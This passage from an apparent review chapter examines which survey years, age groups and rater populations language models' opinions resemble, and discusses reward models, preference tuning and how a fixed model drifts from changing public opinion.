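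To test this, the researchers checked whether the models' estimates reflected when a country had changed. They took the steps in a model's estimates from one wave to the next and measured how well the direction of each step matched the country's real step in the same period. Then they shuffled the model's steps and compared again. Shuffling would not affect the match for a model that moves every country steadily toward self-expression, but it would weaken the match for a model whose estimates capture the timing of changes.

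Gemini and Claude did better with their steps in the right order, though Claude's margin was barely statistically significant. GPT-5.5 and Qwen showed no clear difference. The test is weak for countries with three waves, which have only two steps to swap. Among the 14 countries with four waves, GPT-5.5 also did better in the right order, but Qwen still did not. Qwen's estimates for the ten steadily changing countries had moved further than any other model's, so large movements in a model's estimates don't mean that the timing is right.

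Models did worst when a trend reversed. The survey shows clear reversals in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a model as reproducing a reversal if its path turned by at least 120 degrees in the same wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Across four models and six countries, the models met both criteria in 4 of 24 cases. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned at the right time but did not count, because it covered only 19 percent of the distance.

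If distance is ignored, seven of the 24 turns were sharp. If each new direction were random, a third of the turns, or eight, would be that sharp on average. The models' steps mostly drift in one direction, so a better baseline might be lower. Even so, the count gives little reason to think that the models capture reversals in general.

This matters for the American reversal on same-sex relations after 2022. A model that has learned mainly that acceptance rises over time might estimate higher acceptance in 2024 than in 2021, although the survey shows a fall. The six included no American reversal, so it is still unknown whether models make this mistake.

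The researchers caution that models may contain more information about the past than they reveal when a prompt includes a date. Other experiments support this. For example, GPT-4o-mini wrote convincing 1910s-style prose after a little tuning. *ChronoCulture* also has models estimate percentages, but its questions specify dates, so it can't show which period a model defaults to without one.

### Tests with other surveys

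A model's estimates may also fail to match any year. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) used yearly surveys published by the SANS Institute, a security training company, from 2017 to 2019 and from 2021 to 2025. The respondents work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, and they answered questions about tools, staffing, automation and the handling of alerts.

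The researchers asked seven models to answer as a population of such experts in each survey year, and ran every model ten times per year. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the models' percentages were from the published ones. The match was poor in every year and neither improved nor worsened over time. It was no better for surveys from before a model's training cutoff than for later ones. The models' percentages varied little between runs, so random variation can't explain the poor match.

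Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are stable but insensitive to time. This seems to conflict with the World Values Survey results, in which estimates were closest to the newest wave. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- The models were older and often smaller. They included GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ended in 2021, and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.
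- Working practices in a specialised profession get far less public discussion than religion or homosexuality, so models may have had little text from which to learn how they changed.
- The surveys covered similar topics each year but weren't necessarily identical, so changes in the questions could hide a trend.
- The researchers say that they told the models which year to represent, but the wording of their published prompt template doesn't include a year. It may have been among the background details that the template leaves out.

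The study is still a useful warning for anyone who dates models by their nearest wave. One of the eight surveys must be the closest to each model, even if the match is poor and the other waves are almost as close. An implicit anchor gives only that survey's year, which doesn't show whether the match is meaningful, so it should always come with the model's distance from the anchor and from the other waves.

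Most other research that compares models with surveys of values uses only one wave. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, although that survey has run since 2002 and repeats many of its questions. A study like this can show how well a model matches recent public opinion, but not whether it matches an older wave as well or better.

According to *Probable but Not Valid*, Kim and Lee tuned a model on several waves of the General Social Survey to predict individual people's missing answers. The model did this well but was worse at predicting answers to questions that had never been in the survey. A model tuned on the waves can't be used to find out which wave it would have matched without that training.

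There may be no published study that compares a finished model's undated answers with successive waves of the General Social Survey or Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, though one could exist outside the computer science literature. For the American public, the best available evidence is the World Values Survey. The study by Daryani and colleagues uses its American waves from 1999, 2006, 2011 and 2017, all of which came before acceptance of same-sex relations peaked and then declined.

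## Which age groups' answers models resemble

A survey conducted only once can still give a rough clue to which era's opinions a model reproduces, because its respondents differ in age. Someone who was 70 in 2021 grew up in the 1950s and 1960s and may have formed lasting views then. If a model's answers lag behind the public's, they might therefore resemble older people's answers. Early studies mostly found that models' answers were closer to young people's, but studies of current models disagree with one another.

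### Age, birth cohort and period

Older and younger respondents can differ for two reasons. People's views may change as they grow older, which is an effect of ageing. Or people born at different times may have formed different views and kept them, which is an effect of birth cohort. Across several waves there can also be a period effect, which shifts the answers of people of every age. A simple identity links the three:

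age = survey year − birth year

In a single survey wave, everyone answers in the same year, so a person's age fixes their birth year. Suppose acceptance of same-sex relations is one point lower for each additional year of age. People may become one point less accepting with each year they age, or people born each year may be one point more accepting than those born the year before. Data from one wave can't distinguish between these explanations.

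The following invented figures show why this matters for dating a model. The three age groups are equally large.

| Survey wave | Aged 25 | Aged 45 | Aged 65 | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 2020, if people keep their views for life | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 2020, if views depend only on age | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

If people keep their views as they age, young people in 2000 answer like the whole public in 2020, and old people in 2020 answer like the whole public in 2000. In that case, a model that gives a certain answer 60 percent of the time, the same share as young people in the 2000 survey wave, is 20 years ahead of that wave's public. If views depend only on age, the model still resembles young people, but it doesn't match the public in any year. A researcher who has only the 2000 wave can't tell which is true.

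A second wave would show which 2020 row is right, but it wouldn't fully separate the causes. If ageing lowered everyone's acceptance by a point a year while a general trend raised it by a point a year, each person's answer would stay the same, just as in the row where people keep their views. More waves can't separate steady trends like these because, under the identity, one effect can always produce the same pattern as the other two combined. Any split between cohort and period effects, including the one in *Sexual morality*, therefore rests on an assumption about ageing.

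Old respondents are also an imperfect substitute for an old survey when many people have changed their minds on an issue, such as same-sex relations. A model with the opinions of 1990 would probably be less accepting of them than even the oldest respondents of 2021, so its answers would be closest to theirs but would still differ.

### Six models and six age bands

Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, compared six models with respondents to wave 7 of the World Values Survey. The models included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and several open models, and all of them are now several generations old. The 249 questions fell into 13 categories, such as religion, ethics and security, and the researchers divided respondents into six age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over. Their method had five steps:

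1. Ask the model each question in eight versions that differ in wording and layout, and average the numbered answers.
2. For each category, put the averages into a vector, a list with one number per question. Make the same kind of vector for each age band in each of 62 countries.
3. Use principal component analysis to reduce every vector to three numbers. These kept, on average, at least 72 percent of the variation.
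4. Measure the straight-line distance between the model and each of a country's six age bands, and rank the bands from 1 (nearest) to 6 (furthest).
5. Fit a straight line through the six ranks in order of age and record its slope.

A slope of 1 means that the youngest age band's answers are closest to the model's and each older band's are further away. A slope of −1 means the reverse.

In the United States and China, the models' answers were closer to those of younger people in most categories, with a few exceptions such as happiness and well-being. This tendency was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and the researchers left the reason for future work. Young and old people in those two countries may differ less on many of the questions, in which case small errors would determine which age group ranked closest.

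Of the 78 combinations of model and category, 46 had a slope that was statistically significant at the 10 percent level, compared with about eight expected by chance. All six models had significant slopes on security and on ethical values, which cover questions such as whether abortion is justifiable. However, this test is easier to pass than it looks, because opinions usually change gradually from one age band to the next. If a model's answers lie beyond those of the youngest or oldest band, its similarity to the six bands will follow their age order perfectly.

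Suppose 75 percent of the youngest age band accept something, compared with 72, 68, 62, 55 and 48 percent of the successively older bands. A model at 95 percent and a model at 75 percent would both have a slope of 1, the most youthful result possible, even though the first is 20 points away from the nearest band and the second matches the youngest band exactly.

On one question that the researchers chose as an illustration, ChatGPT's answer was far from that of every age group. They suspect that preference tuning gives models extreme positions, such as firm atheism, that no age group holds on average. They claim only that the models lean toward the young, not that the models' answers resemble young people's answers. If young people are more secular than older people on a question, an even more secular answer makes a model look young, just as an answer beyond that of the newest survey wave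 makes it look up to date.

The eight versions of the prompt also produced inconsistent answers on 56 percent of questions. The researchers accepted the averages because, on 95.5 percent of questions, more than half of the answers fell on the most common option or one next to it. That threshold isn't very demanding on a four-option scale, where an option and its neighbours can cover three of the four.

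Finally, the researchers told ChatGPT to suppose it came from a particular country and age band, then compared its answers with those of Americans in that band. This brought no improvement in eight of the 13 categories. It did work for a question about how often people get news from the radio, where ChatGPT gave higher figures for older groups, as the survey does. People often associate radio listening with age, so a model can get it right from a stereotype, but age differences in less familiar attitudes are harder to guess.

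### The age groups in OpinionQA

OpinionQA's alignment scores for four age groups of Americans allow a comparison of base and tuned models. The gap in the last column is the youngest group's score minus the oldest group's.

| Model | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI, base) | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.028 |
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.795 | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.025 |
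| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.815 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.024 |
| j1-jumbo (AI21, base) | 0.818 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.792 | 0.026 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.029 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.000 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.714 | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.007 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.758 | 0.752 | 0.012 |
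| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.002 |

All four base models match the youngest group best and each older group less well, with the largest drop at age 65. AI21's tuned model keeps this order. OpenAI's tuned models mostly don't, but the main change is that the age groups' scores are closer together. For text-davinci-003, all four scores are within 0.006 of one another, and people aged 50 to 64 have the lowest.

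Santurkar and colleagues list people over 65 among the groups that all the models represent poorly, and note that almost none of the raters for an early OpenAI model were that old. Raters are unlikely to have caused the original gap, because base models, which are trained without raters, also match older people worst in the table. The description hardly applies to text-davinci-003, whose score for people over 65 is almost the same as for everyone else.

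Tuning also didn't bring OpenAI's models closer to young people. From davinci to text-davinci-003, the score fell by 0.095 for the youngest group and by 0.072 for the oldest. Meanwhile, liberals became the closest ideological group, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched ideological groups grew from 0.024 to 0.060. A model can therefore shift toward liberal answers without shifting toward young people's answers, even though young Americans are more liberal on many issues.

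The base models' scores may only reflect how evenly their answers were spread, as with their apparent match with moderates, rather than young people's opinions in the text they learned from. If older Americans give more one-sided answers to these questions than younger ones, a model with evenly spread answers would match older people worst. This difference would also explain why older people's scores fell least after tuning, because one-sided answers from a model would lower its match less with a group that also gives one-sided answers. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on OpinionQA, but it requires no assumption about the age of the text.

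### Word predictions of younger and older adults

Evidence on base models also comes from a cognitive science study that asked people for words instead of opinions. Chao, Cain and Ryskin (2025), in *Language experience and prediction across age groups*, showed 166 adults aged 18 to 35 and 170 aged 50 to 80 the beginnings of sentences, such as "A dog has a good sense of", and asked for the next word. The test used 300 sentences. For each sentence and age group, the researchers calculated the share of people who gave the most common word.

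They then measured how well GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI trained on millions of web pages, could predict those shares. They used its surprisal for each word:

surprisal = −log(probability the model gives the word)

Surprisal is low when a model gives a word a high probability. If GPT-2 predicts the same words as people do, its surprisal should be low for words that most people agree on. GPT-2's surprisal explained 25.3 percent of the variation in the share of younger adults who agreed on a word, and 19.4 percent for older adults. The researchers infer that language statistics learned from web text are closer to those of younger adults.

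The difference between the two age groups is modest, and it was not significant on a second measure, which compared the model's whole spread of possible words with people's. The age groups also mostly agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.934 between their shares across all the sentences.

A further experiment is more useful for separating age from period. The researchers tuned copies of GPT-2 on American texts from single decades, starting with the 1900s. Copies tuned on more recent decades predicted both age groups' answers better, and the pattern across decades was very similar for young and old. Copies tuned on the 1960s, for example, had no particular advantage in predicting older adults' answers, though they should have had one if those adults' language had stayed as it was in their youth. This looks more like a period effect than a cohort effect, since older people seem to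 have kept up with changes in the language.

The copies of GPT-2 tuned on the most recent texts predicted older adults' answers better than the original GPT-2 did, but only came close to it for younger adults. Chao and colleagues suggest that this may have to do with the kind of text. Their corpus balances fiction, non-fiction, magazines and newspapers, which older adults may read more of, while GPT-2 was trained on web text. Training on websites could therefore make a model's answers less like older people's, even if the websites were no newer than the books and newspapers older people read.

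The researchers caution that they tested each person only once, so they can't separate the effects of ageing from those of language experience. Completing a sentence about a dog is also very different from judging whether something is morally wrong. The study makes it plausible that the wording of base models trained on web text is somewhat closer to young people's, but it provides no evidence that these models share young people's opinions.

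### Results for current models

Two later studies compared newer models with age groups, and they are better evidence about present-day models than results on GPT-3.5 and davinci. Neither study supports the claim that models generally answer more like younger people.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* is the broader of the two. It compares ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each question 20 times without suggesting any identity, and took the most frequent answer as the model's. They then scored each model against each person:

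score = average over questions of [1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options]

A generation's score is the average over its members. On average, the ten models' answers matched the youngest and oldest generations less well than the population as a whole. The paper warns that this result comes from combining models with different patterns. If some models matched only the young badly and others only the old, the average would still be best for the generations in the middle. The researchers conclude that how well a model matches young or old people depends mainly on the model.

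If older people held the opinions of earlier decades and all ten models lagged behind the public, all ten should have leaned toward older people's answers, but they did not. A lag of a few years could still be too small to show up in a comparison between generations, so the differences between models don't rule it out.

Age also mattered less than religious denomination or country. The largest gap within any one characteristic was between denominations, with Protestants 0.051 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox respondents. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched countries, Sweden and Bulgaria, was 0.090. The models matched more educated people better and religious people worse. Younger Europeans are on average better educated and less religious than older ones, so a model could be closer to the young for those reasons alone.

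The results for internet use also complicate any simple link between age and how closely models match people's answers. Models matched both the heaviest and the lightest internet users better than average. Heavy users may have written more of the training text, as the researchers suggest, but that can't explain the good match with people who are hardly ever online, many of whom are presumably old.

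Two features of the study could affect its results for age. The main comparison leaves out eight questions that at least one model always declined to answer. Most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, and they may include questions on which the generations differ most. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.7, also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which brings their answers closer to those of groups that avoid extreme answers. The researchers found that this doesn't explain their main results, though it could account for part of the pattern in such models.

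Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, used the same survey wave as *The Generation Gap* but found the opposite lean. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3 42 questions, 100 times each, in English and in Chinese. The prompts mentioned no age or country. In all eight combinations of model and language, the answers were closer to those of people aged 50 and over than to those of people under 50, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

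The researchers hadn't expected this, partly because most of the models also matched internet users better than people who don't use the internet. They suggest that news media and books supply plenty of reliable text about older people's health. That explanation is less convincing because many of the survey's questions are about family, trust or technology, which the researchers treat as stand-ins for health attitudes.

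Their other results suggest a different reason why models matched people over 50 better. On average, the most common answer made up over 80 percent of a model's responses, and models matched a population better on questions where its members agreed more. If people over 50 agree with one another more than younger people do on these 42 questions, any model with such one-sided answers will tend to match them better, regardless of which era its opinions resemble. In OpinionQA, base models spread their answers almost evenly across the options, so a similar difference between age groups might have made these models appear to match older people poorly.

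Some of the study's details are also doubtful. According to the paper, the researchers used the latest versions available in May 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5. The discussion of education attributes a test result to English prompts, but the table lists it under Chinese prompts. Dividing people only at age 50 is also crude, since it groups 18-year-olds with 49-year-olds. The study shows that newer models' answers don't reliably resemble those of younger people, but it isn't good evidence that they resemble those of older people.

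Telling a model whom to represent seems to work better than it did in 2024. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to answer as a Lebanese woman over 50, its score for that group rose from 0.32 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score for American men under 50 also improved. These prompts combined age with nationality and sex, so much of the gain may have come from naming the country. Naming the country also changed models' estimates a lot in the study by Daryani and colleagues.

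None of these comparisons follows the same generation through time, although existing data would allow it. The World Values Survey repeats most of its questions, and Liu, Kaneko and Chu point out that countries reuse the earlier translations. A researcher could compare a model with both people born in the 1950s and the whole public in each wave. In the invented example where people keep their views, a model at 40 percent matches people born in 1955 both at age 45 in 2000 and at age 65 in 2020. If a researcher used only the 2020 wave, the model would seem to resemble older people. The 2000 wave would show that it also matches the whole public of that year.

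## Whether the shift comes from recent judgments or from who made them

On most repeated survey questions, the answer that has become more common over time is also the one that younger, better-educated and more liberal people tend to give. A model that becomes more accepting of same-sex relations during tuning therefore moves toward the views of all these groups, as well as toward recent survey results. The shift alone can't show whether its raters passed on the typical views of their year or were already ahead of the public.

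At least five causes could be at work, and they don't exclude one another:

- Raters apply the standards of the year in which they work, whichever groups they belong to.
- Raters come from groups that are more liberal than the public of any year.
- The developer's policy decides the outcome, through written rules, instructions to raters or the choice of raters.
- The base model already leans one way, and tuning exaggerates the lean.
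- The base model has learned recent opinions from recent web text, and tuning adds little.

Tuning brings a model's opinions up to date in the proper sense only if the date of the judgments makes a difference.

### What is known about raters

OpenAI published two small surveys of its early raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire that 21 of them answered. Their ages, nationalities and levels of education varied, but the group skewed White and American, and 62 percent were women.

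The better-known survey comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 raters who took part, 14 were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. With so few respondents, people 65 or older could still make up as much as about 15 percent of the raters overall.

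Santurkar and colleagues noted that these raters resemble the people whose answers OpenAI's tuned models matched best, but said they couldn't conclude that the raters were responsible because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rates answers for its commercial models. The resemblance is also loose, with education the only clear match. The models moved toward liberal, educated and high-income Americans, but the published survey of raters doesn't cover politics or income, and most of the raters weren't American. The raters were also young, while text-davinci-003 matches all age groups about equally well. Their nationalities alone might even suggest a model less accepting of homosexuality, since some were Bangladeshi and Bangladesh treats sex between men as a crime.

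OpenAI also selected raters partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the company compared their decisions with its staff's, aiming for at least 75 percent agreement. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria. A rater from Manila who passed this screening had judged answers much as OpenAI's researchers did, so it is hard to separate the influence of the raters' backgrounds from that of company policy.

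Few of the raters' judgments concerned moral questions. The reward model was trained on answers to 33,207 prompts. Among the prompts that raters annotated for content, 7.7 percent asked for an opinion and 1.1 percent for a moral judgment. If those prompts were typical, the reward model was trained on fewer than 400 requests for a moral judgment. For most issues in a survey, it probably had to generalize from other subjects, so the base model's lean could still have a large influence.

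Later academic work has recruited a broader group. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two on the participant's values and two on something controversial. They matched the British and American participants to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, though some imbalance remained. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later experiment on personalised models, brought back 530 of the participants.

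| Age | InstructGPT raters (19) | PRISM (1,500) | PRISM-X (530) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 26% | 20% | 15% |
| 25–34 | 47% | 30% | 27% |
| 35–44 | 11% | 16% | 17% |
| 45–54 | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| 55–64 | 5% | 13% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 7% | 8% |

Even in PRISM, half the participants were under 35, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample skews White, Western and educated. These figures are also poor evidence of who rates current commercial models, because the OpenAI surveys are several years old, PRISM's participants worked for researchers, and AI judges have since taken over some of the rating.

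### Whose opinions reward models favour

Preference tuning exaggerates raters' preferences. Developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices before this step, so its scores can be better evidence of what the raters preferred than the finished model's answers.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models from around 2023 on 493 OpinionQA questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into shares:

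share of an answer = exp(its reward) / sum of exp(reward) over all the answers

When a question has two answers, these shares are the split among raters that the reward model would predict. Elle then used the alignment score to compare them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The reward models best matched people from the South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people with extreme political views ranked low. The order of the groups was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 overall, 0.80 among age groups and 0.91 among income groups. OpenAI's tuned models showed nearly the opposite pattern, best matching liberal, educated and wealthy groups.

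*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that seems to contradict Elle's. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. All three of the open reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. One of them, UltraRM, was also among Elle's seven, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict.

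The two studies could both be right because they measured different things. Fulay and colleagues measured which side gets the higher reward, while Elle measured how closely the spread of answers matches a group's. On the baseline topic in Fulay and colleagues' analysis, the left-leaning statement scored 0.52 higher on average, which corresponds to a 63 to 37 split among raters. A model with such mild preferences will be closest to a fairly evenly divided group, much as flat answers made base models look moderate. But starting from an even split, preference tuning with a beta of 0.1 would turn the same gap into 99 percent support for the left-leaning side. These percentages are only illustrative, because reward models don't all use the same scale.

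Comparing topics gives a weak test of whether the date of the judgments matters. If reward models leaned left because raters applied recent standards, the lean should be largest on subjects where opinion has changed most, such as gay rights. Adding each topic's coefficient to the baseline gives the following gaps for the three reward models.

| Topic | Reward gap (positive favours the left-leaning statement) |
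|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 |
| Immigration | 0.35 |
| Taxation | −0.13 |

The gap for LGBTQ+ rights is about the same as the baseline and much smaller than the gap for climate change. This is some evidence against the main cause being when the judgments were made. But the statements on LGBTQ+ rights may be more about current disputes than about the questions on which opinion changed over decades, and each of these gaps has a large margin of error.

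### A lean without any raters' opinions

Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models without using human preferences. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of facts, which included material such as science and encyclopedia entries, and removed the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually wider in the larger models.

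This lean is hard to explain by when moral judgments were made or by the raters' politics. Pythia may have learned from its corpus that accurate writing and left-leaning positions often appear together, and training for accuracy would then bring out that association. Fulay and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that false statements and right-leaning statements share stylistic features, such as more frequent use of "not". A basic model that saw only short sequences of words reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets but showed no clear relationship on the others. The cause is still unknown. The leans were small, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, so its writing style may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like text that models score highly.

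The experiments by Christian and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Reward models trained on identical preferences kept different values, and replacing one preference dataset with another made little difference. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the original model. In the language models themselves, the difference between the Llama and Gemma families grew with model size in nearly every comparison.

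The reward models differ even though they were trained on identical judgments, so part of any shift toward recent opinion plausibly starts in the base model. The size of that part is unknown.

### What each cause predicts

Four kinds of experiment could help separate the causes. The table lists the expected result of each if only one cause were at work.

| Cause | Models tuned before and after a reversal in opinion | Raters reweighted to match that year's population | Same people judge the same answers years later | Checkpoints compared with dated survey waves |
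|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the judgments | Answer reverses with the public | Model still follows that year's public | Judgments move with the public | Shift toward the newest wave in preference tuning |
| Who the raters are | Answer stays with the raters' group | Lean shrinks | No change | Shift toward the raters' group in preference tuning |
| Company policy | Answer changes only when the rules do | Little change | No change under the same instructions | Shift wherever the developer applies its rules |
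| Lean in the base model | Same side both times | Little change | No change | Same side throughout, but more one-sided after tuning |
| Recent web text | Answer reverses only with a newer base model | Little change | No change | Base model already matches the newest wave |

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, can show whether the shift happens before or during tuning. But raters' politics and the date of their work would often produce similar results, so separating them requires one of the other designs.

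### Questions on which opinion reversed

Suppose that between 2021 and 2024, acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 62 to about 55 percent among the public but stayed at 85 percent among young liberals. The 85 percent is invented, but young liberals probably changed less than the public, since Gallup found that most of the recent decline was among Republicans. A researcher could then tune two copies of one base model, one on judgments from 2021 and the other on those from 2024.

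The table shows what would happen if each rater preferred the answer they agreed with, using a beta of 0.1 and a starting point of 50 percent.

| Raters | Split | Reward gap | Acceptance after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the public of 2021 | 62–38 | 0.49 | 99.3% |
| Like the public of 2024 | 55–45 | 0.20 | 88% |
| Like young liberals in either year | 85–15 | 1.73 | Over 99.9% |

Acceptance should fall from 99 to 88 percent if the date of the judgments matters and the raters resemble the public, but stay near 100 if the raters are young liberals. A single model tuned in 2021 would barely help tell these explanations apart, because a hundred runs can't distinguish 99.3 percent from 99.9. The reward models would differ much more clearly, with a gap of 0.49 in one case and 1.73 in the other. Elle's method could measure this gap if the reward models score survey answers on the same scale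 as the ordinary chat answers they learned from.

For finished models, the most useful questions are those on which the majority changed sides. A policy might have the support of 54 percent of the public in one year and 46 percent three years later, while support among young liberals stays at 75 percent. A model trained by raters who resemble the public would support the policy 83 percent of the time in the first year and 17 percent in the later year, while one trained by raters who resemble young liberals would support it nearly every time in both. Policies on transgender people are a promising source of such questions, because Pew Research Center's surveys found growing support for several restrictions between 2022 and 2025.

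No published study seems to have put a question of this kind to models tuned on judgments from different years. Comparing commercial models from 2022 and 2025 would be easier, but the results would be harder to interpret because the base models and developers' rules also changed. For example, if a developer began asking for balanced answers on contested subjects, a model's acceptance rate might fall from 99 percent to 50 percent, and a researcher could mistake that for a response to the change in public opinion. Counting neutral answers and refusals separately would help catch this mistake.

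### Reweighting raters and repeating their judgments

Survey organisations correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from groups it lacks, and developers could treat raters the same way:

weight of a group = its share of the population / its share of the raters

Suppose 90 of 100 raters are under 50, and 80 percent of them prefer the accepting answer, compared with 40 percent of the ten older raters. Without weighting, 76 percent of all raters prefer that answer. If half the population is over 50, each older rater gets a weight of 5 and each younger one a weight of 0.56, which lowers the share to 60 percent. A reward model trained on the weighted judgments should lean less toward acceptance if the raters' ages caused the original lean.

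Reweighting makes the results noisier because a few people count for a lot. In this example, the 100 raters provide only as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't supply the opinions of groups missing from the sample, such as people over 65 in the InstructGPT survey, which had 19 respondents. PRISM is more suitable because every rating comes with a profile of the rater, but its basic questions cover characteristics such as age, education and religion, not political views. If people who sign up for online studies are more liberal than others of the same age and education, weighting by those characteristics won't correct for that difference.

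Asking the same people to judge the same answers again would avoid this problem. Their backgrounds and the answers would stay nearly the same, so a change in their judgments would be good evidence that the date matters. The participants would also be a few years older, but the effect of that should be small. PRISM contains the answers and ratings from late 2023, and *PRISM-X* shows that researchers can find about a third of the participants again.

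The original conversations aren't ideal for this purpose. Participants wrote their own prompts, so few people would have rated the same answers, and the ratings can't be added up into a split on a particular issue. A new study could start with a shared set of answers to survey questions. If 530 people judged one comparison twice and a fifth of them changed their minds, the margin of error on the net change would be just under four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop the size of the one on same-sex relations between 2021 and 2024, but not the smaller changes that are typical over two or three years. The researchers would also have to give participants the same instructions both times, or a new company policy could look like a change in opinion.

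### The explanation from contemporary annotators

Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 match the newest wave of the World Values Survey best because most human feedback comes from contemporary annotators, who reward models for expressing recent views. They also suggest that mobile internet and social media may explain the match by increasing the amount of recent text available for training. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations because they tested only instruction-tuned models, with no base model to show whether the match existed before annotators were involved.

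The researchers consider the smaller variation between countries' scores in the newest wave a further sign of the annotators' influence, but a larger amount of recent text could also reduce the variation.

The annotator explanation is also less likely because the models were estimating how people would respond, not giving their own answers. Raters who prefer accepting answers about homosexuality make a model more likely to express acceptance, but they rarely judge its estimates of what percentage of people in Uruguay would agree. A model is more likely to learn that from news reports, research papers and other text about public opinion. Tuning might still distort the estimates, for example by making a model overestimate how many people share the views it has learned to express. But recent text seems the more plausible explanation for this result.

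Comparing a tuned model with its base version would be a fairly easy way to test this directly. The study included the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, whose base version is also available. The prompt already contained five worked examples, which base models can usually imitate, so the researchers could ask both versions the same 75 questions. If the base version's estimates also came closest to the newest wave, and varied enough to show that it wasn't giving roughly the same estimate for every question, contemporary annotators wouldn't be needed to explain the match. If only the tuned version came closest to that wave, tuning would be the likely cause, but the effect could still come from the raters' politics or Meta's rules rather than from when the judgments were made.

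## What happens to a model's opinions after training stops

Once training ends, a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay the same until the developer trains it again. Its tendency to choose one answer over another also stays the same, while public opinion keeps changing. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the term "value-lock" for the risk that software built on language models will keep reproducing "older, less-inclusive understandings" of social issues.

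Bender and colleagues were mainly concerned with social movements, which deliberately change how people talk about an issue. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and revised articles on earlier shootings. A model trained before these changes would have learned the older account. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models fully often enough to keep up. They thought further tuning might help if developers chose the data carefully, but movements that the media ignore leave little text to learn from.

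This definition assumes that older opinions are less inclusive than present ones, which isn't always true. Acceptance of same-sex relations in the United States fell after 2022, so a model that matched public opinion in 2021 would have expressed more acceptance than the public did in 2024.

### How far a fixed model drifts

Between 2010 and 2018, the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 42 to 57 percent, an average of 1.9 points a year. At that pace, a model that matched the public when its training ended would be 5.6 points behind three years later.

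The drift starts from the date of the opinions the model learned, which is earlier than its release. Ghenis gives GPT-4o's training cutoff as October 2023, and OpenAI plans to shut the model down in January 2027. If GPT-4o had matched public opinion at its cutoff, it would differ by about 6 points by the time it is shut down. Any lag from older training text would add to that gap.

A six-point error is small compared with the effect of preference tuning, which could leave a model at 95 percent acceptance, 33 points above the public in 2021. Drift can reduce that gap while the public is moving toward the model's answer.

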